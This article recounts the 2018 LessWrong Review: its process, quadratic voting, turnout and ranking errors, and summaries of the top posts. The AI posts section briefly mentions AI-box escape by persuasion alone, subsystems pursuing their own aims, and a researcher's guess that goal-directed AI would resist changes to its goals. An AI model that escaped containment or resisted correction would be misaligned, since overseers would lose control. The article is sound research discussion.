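# The 2018 LessWrong Review: process, participation and top-ranked posts

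## What was the 2018 Review, and who took part in it?

In the 2018 Review, held over the winter of 2019–20, established users of the internet forum LessWrong nominated posts from 2018 that had proved useful to them, then criticised the nominated posts and voted on them. Nobody had tried this on the site before, and the five-person team that runs LessWrong and organised the Review called it an experiment.

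LessWrong is a public forum on reasoning and artificial intelligence. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson founded it in 2009, according to Gasarch's *Review of A Map that Reflects the Territory*. A new team officially relaunched it as "LessWrong 2.0" in 2018. Users vote each other's posts and comments up or down, and the running score for a post or a person is called karma. The Alignment Forum is a companion site for technical posts on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. Its posts also appear on LessWrong, so they could enter the Review. Of the 75 posts that reached the ballot, 20 were about AI.

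### The problem and the goals

Authors on LessWrong were rewarded with comments, upvotes and citations by other writers. The organisers described the problems with these rewards in their announcement, *The LessWrong 2018 Review* (November 2019). A careful post tends to draw fewer comments than a provocative one, because it leaves readers less to object to and objecting takes more effort or expertise. Catchy and controversial posts also tend to get more upvotes. And people mostly forget a post once it drops off the front page. The highest honour was a place in the "curated" section, which meant only that the moderators thought a post made a good point. If they had required real rigour, they would almost never have curated anything.

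The announcement based its model for a better system on physics, following an earlier strategy document by the user habryka. Physicists publish new ideas in journals, and the ideas that prove both important and true end up in textbooks, from which the next generation learns. LessWrong had worked hard on the early stages, brainstorming and half-formed drafts, but had little for the later ones. A year later the organisers repeated the complaint in *The LessWrong 2019 Review*, describing comments and upvotes as "ephemeral and frequently news-driven".

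The team disagreed about whether a large crowd or a few trusted thinkers should do the judging at the final stage, and whether they should judge truth or usefulness. The announcement said confidently, however, that the exercise should look at older posts, because after a year readers can ask whether an idea that once seemed exciting has become a tool they use.

The first goal was to give authors better long-term incentives. Many good posts open with a label such as "thinking out loud". If such a post has become the best reference on its subject two years later, its author should have a reason to tidy it up. The organisers hoped that prizes and a printed book would provide that reason. The second goal was to produce a "best of 2018" collection for people who do not follow the site daily. The third was to create common knowledge (knowledge that everyone has and knows the others have) of where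 the community stood on disputed posts. Users upvote some posts because they agree with them and others because they find the hypothesis exciting, and a karma score combines both kinds of vote. Disagreement showed up mainly in comments from a vocal minority.

### The stages, planned and actual

| Stage | Open to | Announced dates | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nomination | Users with 1,000 or more karma | 20 November – 1 December 2019 | Took about two weeks |
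| Review | All users | 1–31 December 2019 | Began about 8 December, ended 19 January 2020 |
| Voting | Users with 1,000 or more karma | 1–7 January 2020 | 8–19 January 2020 |

A nomination was a comment explaining how a post had been useful over the long term. The organisers noted in their retrospective, *reviewing the review* (February 2020), that most nominations were brief and that people saved their fuller praise for the reviews. The team wanted between 50 and 100 contenders and planned to set the required number of nominations to produce that many. Requiring two nominations gave 75. Authors could withdraw a nominated post, or leave it in with a warning that they would have no time to revise it. None withdrew, according to *Please Critique Things for the Review!* (January 2020), the organisers' appeal for more criticism.

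Reviewing took longer than planned. An update to *The Review Phase*, the post that opened this stage in December, conceded that it had been "pretty silly" to expect a month's work from people who were travelling for the holidays. The team added two weeks, and later most of a third. They also dropped their plan to finish reviewing before voting began, because they still wanted more reviews and expected some voters to write them. The retrospective adds that some people might want to change their votes after reading a new review.

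The overlap between reviewing and voting seems to have helped. The site had 72 reviews when voting opened, 82 by about 11 January and 120 at the close, so two in five arrived during the twelve days of voting. However, the appeal for criticism went out in those same days and may explain much of the increase.

The organisers dropped two other parts of the plan. Voters were originally going to score each post from 1 to 10, but the team switched to quadratic voting, in which each further vote for the same post uses up more of a voter's points. A post was also supposed to need at least one review to reach the ballot, but all 75 went forward, although only "most" of them had a review by the final count.

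### How many took part

Users published more than 2,000 posts in 2018, and 75 of them, fewer than 4%, reached the ballot. Each of the 75 had at least two nominations, but users wrote only 207 nominations in total, so the average was fewer than three per post. Ben Pace, a member of the team, reported in *2018 Review*, the post that announced the results, that 39 users had written the 120 reviews and 59 of the 430 eligible users had voted.

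Turnout was 14%, but the 430 eligible users were all the accounts in the database with more than 1,000 karma, including those of people who had long since stopped visiting. A participant called Ruby, replying to the appeal for criticism, wrote that only about 130 of those users looked at at least one post in a given week, and about 150 in a given month. Turnout among the weekly users was at most 45%, because some of the 59 voters may have come back just to vote. A commenter on the results mentioned that the team had also emailed inactive users.

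The reviewers' share also depends on which users they are compared with. Ruby counted 32 reviewers in early January and put them at 20–25% of the active eligible users. Since anyone could write a review, some of the 32 had less than 1,000 karma. Another participant checked and found that about 80% were above that threshold, which makes roughly 26 people, or a fifth of the weekly figure. Among everyone with more than 100 karma, the share was 8–10%.

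So active users took part at a respectable rate. However, 59 voters may not show where "the community" stood, which was the third goal. Users below 1,000 karma could not vote, and most users above that threshold did not. The Review recorded the opinions of a few dozen committed regulars, and their high turnout does not make them more representative of other users.

Of the 82 reviews in the early-January count, 24 were by authors reviewing their own posts. The organisers had asked for these self-reviews, and it is useful to learn from an author that an idea has stayed central to their thinking, or that they no longer believe it. But 18 of the 32 reviewers had written at least one, leaving 14 who had reviewed only other people's posts. Without the self-reviews, there were 58 reviews, fewer than one for each post on the ballot.

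### What a good review did

*The Review Phase* suggested several kinds of review. A user could report how a post had changed their work or habits, place it in a wider debate as a good book review does, or test one checkable claim. A week later, an organiser added that reviewers who tried to judge whether a post belonged in the book were writing less useful reviews than those who tried to inform others.

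The organisers' favourite example was Vanessa Kosoy's review of *Realism about rationality* (Ngo, 2018), an essay on whether intelligence has a clean theory. The essay contrasts momentum, which has a precise equation and which physicists can prove things about, with evolutionary fitness, which is indispensable to biology but has no simple formula because it depends on the whole organism and its surroundings. Ngo used "realism about rationality" to name the mindset in which intelligence looks more like momentum. Ngo doubted this view, and therefore also doubted agent foundations, the line of alignment research that looks for a mathematical theory of agents.

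Kosoy and Ngo had argued about this when the essay came out, without reaching agreement. Kosoy held that since rationality tells us how to find the right theory of physics, it must be at least as fundamental as physics and should have a simple theory too. Ngo answered that mathematics lets us analyse noughts and crosses but is far more complicated than the game.

For the Review, Kosoy rebuilt the case from scratch, describing the sciences as a tower with fundamental physics at the bottom and fields like biology and economics higher up. The higher floors are messier because they deal with particular parts of the world, and a theory cannot be simpler than the description of the part it covers. Scientists still use mathematics on every floor, but on higher floors it is less accurate or requires measuring more quantities. Kosoy proposed that the study of intelligence is a tower of its own, with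 an abstract theory of rational agents as the foundation. Each further detail, such as a particular kind of computer or a particular environment, adds a messier floor. Kosoy can therefore agree with Ngo that brains and neural networks are messy and still expect a clean theory underneath.

Kosoy then considered whether anyone building AI needs the bottom floors of the tower. The relevant floor depends on the danger. An aircraft engineer who worries about the wings breaking needs mechanics, while one who worries about the fuel exploding needs chemistry. Kosoy traced the danger from AI to "Goodhart's curse", the tendency of a powerful optimiser with an imperfect target to find the cases where the target and the real aim differ. That is a property of optimisation in general, so the relevant floor is near the bottom. The argument depends heavily on this step, because someone who thinks the danger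 lies in the details of how particular systems learn could accept the whole tower and still see little use for its foundations.

The appeal for criticism praised the review for condensing a long back-and-forth into one digestible comment. It also answered a worry that had kept some people from reviewing, that they had already given their views a year earlier and had nothing to add. Other reviewers of the essay were harsher. The alignment researcher Abram Demski thought it was a straw man of the view it described, and Ngo replied that the criticism had exposed real flaws. Ngo later added a note to the essay saying that, as of 2020, a follow-up comment summarised the idea better. Some years later Ngo reported a dramatic change of mind and endorsed something very close to the realism the essay had questioned.

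### Why more people did not review or vote

The appeal for criticism led to a debate about whether there was a shortage of reviews. A user called Bendini compared the number of reviews with the flow of new posts, which take more effort and carried no prize, and found the lack of reviews "both puzzling and concerning". Ruby replied that 33 users with more than 1,000 karma had written 95 new posts between 8 December and 3 January, while 32 people had written 82 reviews over a slightly longer period. Ruby was pleasantly surprised by this and would not have been puzzled by a fifth as many reviews. The more optimistic members of the team had planned for having to write all the reviews themselves.

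The most common complaint was that reviewing felt like work. One user had made it a priority for their free time but still couldn't see how to get through most of the list, because each post needed a proper rereading. Another felt "a vague moral obligation" to review but had already commented on the posts they cared about. This user hadn't voted either, because they had forgotten most of the posts and didn't trust a vote that would mainly reflect how much they now agreed with each one. An organiser replied that nobody had to cover the whole list. The hope was that each long-standing user would review one to five posts. The organiser added that a short "I still endorse what I said then" was useful, and that unsure voters could vote weakly.

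The prize money did not help much. The organisers had set aside $2,000 for reviewers, as much as for the top authors. One commenter estimated that reviewers would earn about $40 an hour if the 82 reviews had taken 45 minutes each and the team divided the money by time spent. Those figures in fact give about $33, and the final total of 120 reviews would lower it to $22. The commenter expected the real value to be lower than the estimate, since a few reviewers would probably take most of the prizes and any one review would most likely earn nothing. An organiser replied that the prize was meant to signal how much reviews mattered, and acknowledged that paying people directly might work better.

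Bendini also pointed to problems that are harder to fix with money. A new post brings its author more recognition than a comment on an old post. Bendini's single post had led to introductions to about 50 people, while the comments had led to none. LessWrong essays also tend to state one or two large ideas and then explain them, so a reviewer who cannot examine the evidence has to accept or attack the whole idea. The organisers agreed that reviewing such essays was difficult, and too much to do in a month. They suggested that a reviewer list the questions that would settle whether a post was right, without trying to answer them all.

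One user objected to the entire project and would not have joined on any terms. They argued that part of being rational is weighing ideas for yourself, that a panel of curators teaches people to stop doing so, and that useful posts will collect citations anyway. A defender of the Review replied that the problem lies in how people cite. Nobody has time to check every post they cite, so each person trusts the author, and a post can become a standard reference despite a flaw that a few hours' work would have exposed. The defender had begun auditing *Eternity in Six Hours*, a paper on settling other galaxies that many people rely on when they argue about the value of the far future. They knew of few others who had tried to check its claims systematically.

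## How did the vote work, and how far can the ranking be trusted?

*The LessWrong 2018 Review* initially announced a 1–10 scale, on which a score of 6 or more meant the voter would be happy to see the post in the "best of 2018" collection, and 10 meant they could imagine nothing better. A month later, Ben Pace proposed a different system in *Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review* (December 2019) and gave readers a week to find a serious flaw in it.

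Pace reasoned that if every vote uses the same amount of a fixed budget, a voter does best to spend it all on one favourite. If each further vote for the same post uses more of the budget than the last, the voter has a reason to spread votes across several posts. The ballot then shows how much the voter values each post relative to the others, as well as the order. A 1–10 rating has no budget, so a voter can give 10 to everything they like. During the vote, an organiser made a similar point about karma, saying that an upvote means only that a post seems good, while this ballot made people decide whether it was better than another post.

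The exact price of each vote matters, as a commenter explained after Pace guessed that any rising price would do. A sensible voter keeps buying votes for a post until the next one costs more than it is worth to them. If the nth vote costs n points, they buy five votes when each is worth 5 points to them and ten when each is worth 10, so the number of votes is proportional to the value. If the nth vote cost n² points, a post worth four times as much would get only twice as many votes. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, make the same point about public elections, where only a quadratic total cost makes the price of the next vote rise in a straight line. They conclude that this produces the best outcome for the voters as a whole, provided that what people will pay for a vote is proportional to how much they care about changing the result.

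### The ballot

Pace could fill in a trial ballot for 75 posts in about 20 minutes, but Raemon, another organiser, needed about two hours of hard work and feared that most people would find the system too complicated. Jameson Quinn, whose primer on voting theory was on the ballot, suggested letting people choose between plain ratings and quadratic votes. The team combined the two, as *Voting Phase UI* (Raemon, 2019) describes.

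Voters first sorted posts into five buckets, scored from −1 to 3: No, Neutral, Good, Important and Crucial. The team included only one negative bucket because, in its own tests, people wanted to mark down few posts heavily. The site then converted the buckets into quadratic votes. Only the relative placing counted, so putting every post in Crucial had the same effect as putting every post in Good. The conversion used whole votes and usually left part of the 500-point budget unused (Pace's ballot used 416 points). Voters could keep the result or adjust individual votes, and could make changes until voting closed.

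The first vote for a post cost 1 point, the second cost 2, and so on, so v votes cost v(v+1)/2 points. In Pace's example, a voter gives three posts 5, 8 and 1 votes, which cost 15, 36 and 1 points, or 52 in total. A voter could give a single post at most 31 votes, for 496 points, since 32 would cost 528. Negative votes were supposed to cost the same as positive ones. A post's score was its positive votes minus its negative votes.

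### Objections before the vote

Quinn was "generally very skeptical" of quadratic voting. The proofs that it gives the best result assume that voters act strategically but independently. Quinn argued that in practice people mostly vote strategically when there are factions, and factions coordinate. Quinn also thought that quadratic voting resists coordinated groups no better than other methods, and perhaps worse, and that every fix creates new problems. Quinn was about 70% sure of each of these steps and saw a 50% chance that the whole idea was a mistake.

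Groups of voters can gain by coordinating. Suppose two voters have different favourites and each uses 55 points to give their own favourite 10 votes. If they agree to give 5 votes to each of the two posts instead, both posts still get 10 votes, but each voter uses only 30 points.

One commenter replied that most of the known ways to collude were unavailable here. Nobody could invent extra voters or add decoy posts to the ballot, because the organisers knew who the voters were and had fixed the list of posts. Vote trading was still possible. A variant of quadratic funding, a related method, made trading less profitable, but the commenter knew of nobody who had adapted it to voting. Weyl has also examined how quadratic voting holds up under collusion and other strains, and judged rival schemes from economic theory highly fragile by comparison. Quinn, though, was comparing it with ordinary voting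 methods, which are a tougher standard.

After more thought, Quinn found it surprisingly hard to suggest anything better. Quinn called the review "nearly the ideal use case" because the voters were engaged, liked mathematics and mostly respected each other, and the organisers wanted to build a community at least as much as they wanted the optimal list.

Another objection was that the planned book gave voters a reason to hold back votes from their favourites. The organisers expected to print about 25 of the 75 posts, and once a post was sure of a place, further votes for it would be wasted. The commenter who raised the problem feared that "Embedded Agents" and its companion posts would lose votes, and that people would start to second-guess each other, since those who kept voting for a safe post would be securing its place while others used their votes elsewhere. Pace's plan to publish the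 standings halfway through would have made this tactical voting easier.

Someone suggested keeping the votes private. The objector thought voters would still guess which posts were safe, but expected most of them to act in good faith. "Embedded Agents" came first with 209 votes, so any holding back by voters didn't keep it from the top place.

### A cheaper way to cast the same ballot

After the results came out, a commenter noticed that most voters had wasted some of their budget. Only the differences between a voter's scores for the posts affect the ranking. A voter can therefore lower every score by one, including the neutral ones, without changing the ranking, and may then have points left to use.

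A second commenter gave an example with 50 posts, in which a voter gives five of them 10 votes each and ignores the rest. The commenter used a simpler rule than the site's, squaring the number of votes on each post to get the points used, so this ballot uses 5 × 100 = 500 points. Changing the 10s to 9s and the zeros to −1s reduces the total to 5 × 81 + 45 × 1 = 450. The reduction is much smaller under the site's real rule, where ten votes use 55 points and nine use 45, so the two ballots use 275 and 270.

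Under the real rule, lowering a positive vote of v by one saves v points, and lowering a neutral vote to −1 uses 1 point. The voter in the example saves 50 points on the five favourites and uses 45 on the other posts. On the actual ballot, with 70 other posts, the same voter would have used 70 points to save 50. The trick therefore helped people who had cast many positive votes and hurt those who backed a few favourites and left everything else neutral.

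Authors had a further incentive to vote everyone else's posts down, since this helped their own posts, which they couldn't vote for. One commenter admitted to subtracting two from every vote for both reasons, but doubted that anyone else had. An organiser pointed out that about ten voters hadn't spent their full budget, so few people seemed to be looking for the best strategy. The organiser still thought that the natural way to fill in a ballot should be the efficient one, because otherwise the system favours people who look for tricks.

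### Mistakes in running the vote

For roughly the first half of the voting period, the site showed everyone the posts in the same order, from fewest nominations to most. A user, gjm, noticed this and expected it to favour posts near the top, since people tire of a long list and most votes are positive. Ruby checked, and the team shuffled the list for each voter from about 13 January. Ruby first estimated that 25–50% more people had voted on the posts in favoured positions. The figure published with the results was 15–30%, perhaps because the shuffled lists had diluted the effect by then. The most-nominated posts, at the bottom, had drawn as many voters as those at the top, so the fixed order disadvantaged the posts in the middle.

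Pace thought the effect on the ranking was probably small. But the typical post had 17 voters, and 15–30% of 17 is about three to five people. Pace also estimated that moderate votes from two or three people could move a post about ten places. The best reason to agree with Pace is that someone who votes on a post only because it is near the top of the page probably doesn't feel strongly about it.

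The team also mistakenly gave voters a free negative vote on each post. Their equation was off by one for negative numbers. The formula v(v+1)/2 has the same error if the minus sign is kept, giving 0 instead of 1 for a vote of −1, and 6 instead of 10 for a vote of −4. Under the correct calculation, 18 voters had exceeded their vote budgets. The team weakened each of those voters' negative votes by one and left the other ballots unchanged. This moved a few posts by one place and even fewer by two or three.

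The last problem was a ballot that had used 10,000 points when the budget was 500. The team had planned to scale down any ballot that was slightly over budget, but scaling this one down would have turned most of its votes into zeros. They discarded it without looking at who had cast it or which posts it favoured.

### How much a few voters could move

These mistakes probably mattered less than the small number of voters. Only 59 people voted, and most of them left most posts neutral. Pace estimated that a change of 10 to 15 votes would move a post about ten places, and advised readers to trust the ranking to within about ten places.

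The published results show how much influence one person could have. For a few posts the organisers listed votes that were too extreme to fit on their charts, so it is possible to take out a single vote and work out the ranking again:

| Post | Extreme vote | Actual place | Place without that vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Embedded Agents" | +17 | 1st | 1st |
| "Anti-social Punishment" | +20 | 7th | Joint 19th |
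| "Decoupling vs Contextualising Norms" | +23 | Joint 38th | Joint 54th |
| "Circling" | −17 | Joint 53rd | 42nd |
| "Realism about rationality" | −30 | Joint 55th | Joint 31st |

These are the most extreme cases, but four of the five posts moved by more than ten places. The vote of −30 against Ngo's essay used 465 points, nearly a voter's whole budget. gjm wondered whether the voter had clicked No on only that post and the site had inflated the result. But the organisers had capped the conversion to prevent this, so that a lone No could not go below −6, which means the voter chose −30 deliberately.

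The top of the ranking is much firmer. The first three posts scored 209, 183 and 133, and the fourth scored 98. One more voter could in theory have closed the 35-vote gap between third and fourth place, but only by using most of a budget on those two posts, because 18 votes for one and 17 against the other would have taken 324 points. Swapping the first two would have taken 196 points. Only 28 votes separated fourth place from twentieth.

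The order also depended on who voted. Before the vote, Pace had addressed the worry that many users couldn't judge technical posts about AI by saying that voters would sensibly rely on people they trusted. The team later published separate totals for voters who used the Alignment Forum. Their top four matched the overall top four, in the same order. Without their votes, the first two posts keep their places, but "Arguments about fast takeoff", Paul Christiano's essay on how suddenly AI might transform the world, drops from fourth place to outside the top 30, because 60 of its 98 votes came from Alignment Forum users.

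Pace found the disagreement among voters more interesting than the exact ranking. Every post on the ballot had at least five positive votes, and all but one had at least one negative vote. A middling score could therefore mean that voters were lukewarm about a post or split over it, and only the spread of votes shows which.

### Comparison with karma

The posts' results in the vote were only moderately correlated with their karma scores. A commenter calculated the correlation for the 75 posts, on a scale where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.355, or 0.425 without one post that had an extremely low score. Squaring these figures suggests that karma accounts for between an eighth and a fifth of the variation in the vote.

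Some agreement between karma and the vote was inevitable. People who had liked a post in 2018 would probably still like it, and high-karma posts stay on the front page for longer, so more voters would have read them. It is harder to tell why the correlation was weak. Voters may have corrected errors in the karma ranking, as the organisers hoped, but random noise in a vote with 17 voters per post would also weaken any correlation. So would the nominations, which had already removed nearly all of the posts that users thought little of. Nominators also passed over the 2018 post with the highest karma, a post-mortem of the website Arbital, so it was not on the ballot.

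Another commenter saw a fairly steady relationship up to about 150 karma and a much looser one above that, and suspected that users upvote popular posts partly because they are already popular. An organiser noted that until June 2018 the site counted every upvote at the user's full strength, which could also have inflated the scores of widely read posts. Someone else attributed the pattern to three unusual posts.

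### "Affordance Widths" and the question of reputation

*Affordance Widths* finished last with a score of −142, and the next lowest score was −10. The essay is about behaviour that people can do too little or too much of, such as being assertive in a job interview. Some people have a wide safe range between seeming weak and seeming arrogant, others have a narrow one, and some have none, so whatever they do counts against them. Advice from people with a wide range is useless to people with none, because no adjustment will help until their range widens.

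Some readers found the post valuable. One had used its concept three or four times since reading it, and another wrote that it had made them more empathetic. But many voters marked it down because they objected to its author, who had become an outcast in the community. The total included a single vote of −29, but the post would have come last by a wide margin even without it.

One organiser thought the essay was basically true but not good enough for the book, and could believe it deserved a slightly negative score. They did not believe that voters who didn't know the author would have given it a score near −140. They expected any post by a similarly unpopular author to do as badly, however important its ideas, so they worried that voters had also ranked the other posts partly by prestige, which would be harder to see.

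A voter who had spent many points against the essay defended the decision. They considered the essay mediocre on its merits, but had understood the vote to be about whether it belonged in a "best of 2018" book, all things considered. They thought the essay was designed to justify the author's own behaviour, and that printing it would send a very bad message to women and other vulnerable people interested in LessWrong. This, they wrote, was their main objection, not who the author was. The organiser agreed that the voter had done nothing wrong, and blamed the ballot for combining every consideration into one number.

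The original announcement had promised to ask separately which posts were useful and which were "epistemically sound", meaning well reasoned and honest about the evidence. One commenter on Pace's proposal tried rating the posts on both scales and gave all but a handful the same score on each. Raemon also expected voters to blur the two judgements, and suggested standard comments that they could attach to a post whose reasoning was better or worse than its score implied.

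It was also unclear whether telling voters to ignore reputation would have helped. The results would decide who appeared in the book, so the vote would confer prestige whatever the instructions said. The organiser who worried about prestige had accepted the single question because, if the team had asked people to judge only the ideas, those who followed the instruction would have lost influence to those who ignored it.

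## Which posts came top, and what did reviewers make of them?

The two highest-scoring posts explain one institute's approach to AI alignment, and the third is an essay on how to argue honestly. The table lists 15 of the leading posts in order of score, with the last two tied.

| Post | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| "Embedded Agents" | Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant | AI |
| "The Rocket Alignment Problem" | Eliezer Yudkowsky | AI |
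| "Local Validity as a Key to Sanity and Civilization" | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Not AI |
| "Arguments about fast takeoff" | Paul Christiano | AI |
| "The Costly Coordination Mechanism of Common Knowledge" | Ben Pace | Not AI |
| "Toward a New Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation" | Abram Demski | AI |
| "Anti-social Punishment" | Martin Sustrik | Not AI |
| "The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life" | Scott Alexander | Not AI |
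| "Babble" | alkjash | Not AI |
| "The Loudest Alarm Is Probably False" | orthonormal | Not AI |
| "The Intelligent Social Web" | Valentine | Not AI |
| "Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior" | Rohin Shah | AI |
| "Is Science Slowing Down?" | Scott Alexander | Not AI |
| "A voting theory primer for rationalists" | Jameson Quinn | Not AI |
| "Robustness to Scale" | Scott Garrabrant | AI |

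Six of these 15 posts (40%) are about AI, compared with 20 of the 75 on the ballot (27%). The vote was noisy, so the order of the lower places is unreliable, but the AI posts clearly did well.

Voters who used the Alignment Forum particularly liked "Are minimal circuits daemon-free?", which an organiser noted under *2018 Review* was in their top ten across all subjects. The post asks whether the smallest program that can do a job might still contain a "daemon", a part that pursues its own aim. Demski's "An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated", also about AI, was the only post that nobody voted against.

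### Agents and rockets

Demski, Garrabrant and Yudkowsky all worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the main centre for agent foundations, which is the research programme Ngo doubted in his essay. In *Embedded Agents*, Demski and Garrabrant (2018) ask what it would mean to build a robot that learns for itself how to achieve a goal in the real world.

"Embedded Agents" begins with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sits outside the game, sends it inputs and sees what comes back. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can change his brain. Emmy, however, is part of the world she is trying to influence. She is much smaller than that world, and her own thinking is one of the things she can alter.

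Standard theories of rational choice describe agents like Alexei. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that these theories assume an agent acts on its surroundings from outside, knows how its actions relate to results, and can model everything in full detail. Emmy can do none of this, which leads to four problems.

Decision theory is the problem of how Emmy should choose. Alexei can work out what each button would do and press the best one, but Emmy's choice is an event in the world she is modelling, and she will make only one choice. If she understood herself well enough to predict it, it is unclear what it would mean for her to ask what would happen if she chose differently.

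The problem of embedded world-models is that Emmy's picture of the world has to fit inside her head, which is a small part of that world. The usual theory of learning from evidence assumes that the learner's list of hypotheses includes the true one, but the full truth about Emmy's world is too big to be on her list.

Robust delegation is the problem Emmy faces when she improves herself or builds a smarter successor. She needs the new agent to pursue her goals, although she can't follow all of its reasoning. People who build an AI more capable than themselves face the same problem.

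The last problem, subsystem alignment, is that Emmy's own parts may work against her. If she sets up a powerful search process to help her think, it may find something that works towards a different goal.

Readers who commented on *Embedded Agents* on the Alignment Forum were enthusiastic. One called it the friendliest explanation of MIRI's agenda available at the time, and another said it was the first thing they had read on alignment that addressed the right questions. A third had made its terms part of their basic intellectual toolkit. They were all praising a clear account of some problems, which people can do while disagreeing about whether the research will make progress. Readers debated the research's prospects mostly under Ngo's essay.

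One commenter asked Garrabrant what percentage of the alignment problem embedded agency covers. He gave no figure and said the aim of the research was to find out what the other large pieces are. He compared agent foundations to science and most other alignment work to engineering. Engineers, he said, start from a plan, then find and fix its flaws, while his group was trying to build up understanding until the problem looked easier.

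He illustrated this with a puzzle he had once given Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, about how a fixed number of very simple robots that can communicate only locally could get through any maze. Hubinger guessed a solution, looked for a maze that defeated it, repaired the guess and tried again. By Hubinger's account, Garrabrant instead proved everything he could about the robots until one of the results was a solution. Garrabrant thought the story didn't quite capture his approach but couldn't improve on it. He also acknowledged that such work is more likely to help if powerful AI is a long way off. Anyone who expects it soon therefore has a reason to value the agenda less than the voters valued the post.

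Yudkowsky's *The Rocket Alignment Problem* defends the same style of research through a fictional dialogue, set in a world that has rockets but no calculus. Alfonso has heard speculation about "spaceplanes" attacking cities. Beth worries instead that nobody knows where to point a rocket so that it reaches the moon. Her institute studies how to fire a cannonball so that it circles the Earth and passes through its starting point over and over. Nobody plans to do this, and real rockets have to deal with wind and weather, but Beth thinks people who can't work out the path of an idealised cannonball aren't ready to aim a rocket.

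Most details of the dialogue stand for something in MIRI's work. For example, the cannonball problem, called "tiling positions", stands for "tiling agents", the question of how an AI could guarantee that the successors it builds will behave as it does.

A reviewer who first read the dialogue in January 2020 judged it "pretty good" and the analogy elegant, but thought it was unfairly set up in MIRI's favour. If a rocket misses the moon, its builders can launch another, so a sceptic in Beth's world can say that people should launch some rockets and learn from what happens. For AI, the best answer is that a failure could end the world, but that answer isn't available in the rocket story.

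The reviewer then continued the argument without the analogy. The sceptic proposes experimenting on AIs only slightly smarter than people, behind security that only a much smarter AI could break. MIRI's defender replies that such systems may be a poor guide to extremely smart ones. The defender adds that Yudkowsky, using only communication, twice persuaded the guard to let him out of a supposedly inescapable box.

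The reviewer also questioned how the theory would be used. Someone who understands how objects move through space has most of what they need to reach the moon, because they can apply that knowledge through a rocket's controls. A theory of how a superintelligence reasons would leave out what it wants and what it can see, and the reviewer couldn't think of an equivalent to the controls. They also found that decoding the analogy took more effort than reading MIRI's case directly.

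Another commenter sided with the spaceplane designers, arguing that engineers could fit a rough curve relating the rocket's thrust to the moon's position and manage without a full theory of gravity. A defender answered that Yudkowsky was describing how he sees the field so that readers could consider whether he is right, not offering the story as evidence that alignment resembles rocketry. That seems a fair reading, but it means the dialogue will help sceptics understand his view without giving them a new reason to hold it.

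### Two disputes about advanced AI

In "Arguments about fast takeoff", Christiano tried to make a vague disagreement measurable. "Takeoff" is the period when AI transforms the world. Christiano calls it slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it doubles over any one-year period. One reader worked out that the four years must end before the one year begins. Otherwise the definition would be trivial, because in a growing economy any year in which output doubles is also the last year of a four-year period in which it at least doubles.

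Even a slow takeoff would be dramatic, with output doubling in four years, or growing by about 19% a year. One commenter thought "slow" was a misleading word for it.

Christiano argues that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, and that a worse version of general AI would have almost as big an impact. The world should therefore be changing very quickly before anyone builds the better version. He thought this reasoning had a great historical record, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. The disagreement matters for planning because, on his view, people will have to deal with the first truly general systems in a world that weaker AI has already transformed, while on the rival view the world will look much as it did in 2018, except that someone is about to gain a decisive advantage.

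The counter-argument Christiano took most seriously compares humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzee brains are about a third the size of ours, but chimpanzees are far worse at making technology, so perhaps a modest improvement in AI could also bring an enormous jump. He replied that evolution did not select chimpanzees for scientific ability, whereas engineers will try to make every version of their AI useful. A commenter pointed out that people of average intelligence have brains about the size of the mathematician John von Neumann's. Christiano thought his reply still worked, though less well, because evolution came closer to selecting humans for technical ability.

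Several readers said the essay had moved them towards slow takeoff. One reader, who already knew Christiano's position, moved the other way because they had expected such a careful post to be more convincing and counted their disappointment as evidence against slow takeoff. A reviewer praised the essay for being charitable to opponents but advised against printing it, because it starts in the middle of a conversation that a newcomer wouldn't have followed. Another person was more inclined to nominate the graph Raemon drew in the comments.

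Christiano has since become less confident in slow takeoff. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) reported that he gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* who had talked to him wrote that he now thought slow takeoff, by his own definition, was 40% likely.

In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, Shah challenged a different reason for expecting dangerous AI. Under expected utility theory, an agent should give each outcome a number and choose the action with the highest average, weighted by probability. Coherence arguments show that for any strategy that violates the theory, some other strategy does at least as well in every case and better in some. For example, someone who will pay a little to swap an apple for a banana, the banana for a cherry and the cherry for an apple ends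 up with the original apple and less money. A superintelligence wouldn't make mistakes like that, so the worry is that it must be maximising some utility function and will pursue its goal relentlessly.

Shah answered that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. A robot that only twitches, for example, maximises a function that assigns 1 to any history in which it makes exactly the twitches it does make and 0 to all others, although nobody would say it was trying to achieve anything. Since the same trick works for any behaviour, we can't predict what a machine will do just from knowing that it maximises some utility function. To conclude that it will chase goals, we need a further assumption, such as that its utility function is simple.

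Vanessa Kosoy read the post as part of Shah's wider view that the best way to solve alignment is to design AI that isn't goal-directed, and summarised the argument by calling expected utility maximisation a "vacuous constraint". Daniel Filan, who worked with Shah at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, thought the main claim was strictly true but the title less so. Filan wrote that refusing to give someone unlimited money for nothing is also a kind of coherence, and that it does imply some goal-direction. Shah replied that no theorem rules out even giving the money away, since people might give everything to someone more capable who shared their aims.

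Filan was on the worried side of the debate and wanted the post in the book partly to provoke that side into making better arguments. Filan's review listed questions that side would have to answer, such as how far people will make AI systems goal-directed simply because people want to get things done. Filan guessed that the systems would resist most changes to their goals unless someone worked specifically to prevent that resistance.

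A user, Brangus, had already replied in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He accepted Shah's logic but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Filan didn't find the reply's theory of goals compelling. Shah, reviewing his own post a year later, still agreed with it and was "somewhat sad" that it was still needed. He had thought the point was obvious once made, but didn't think the community believed it yet.

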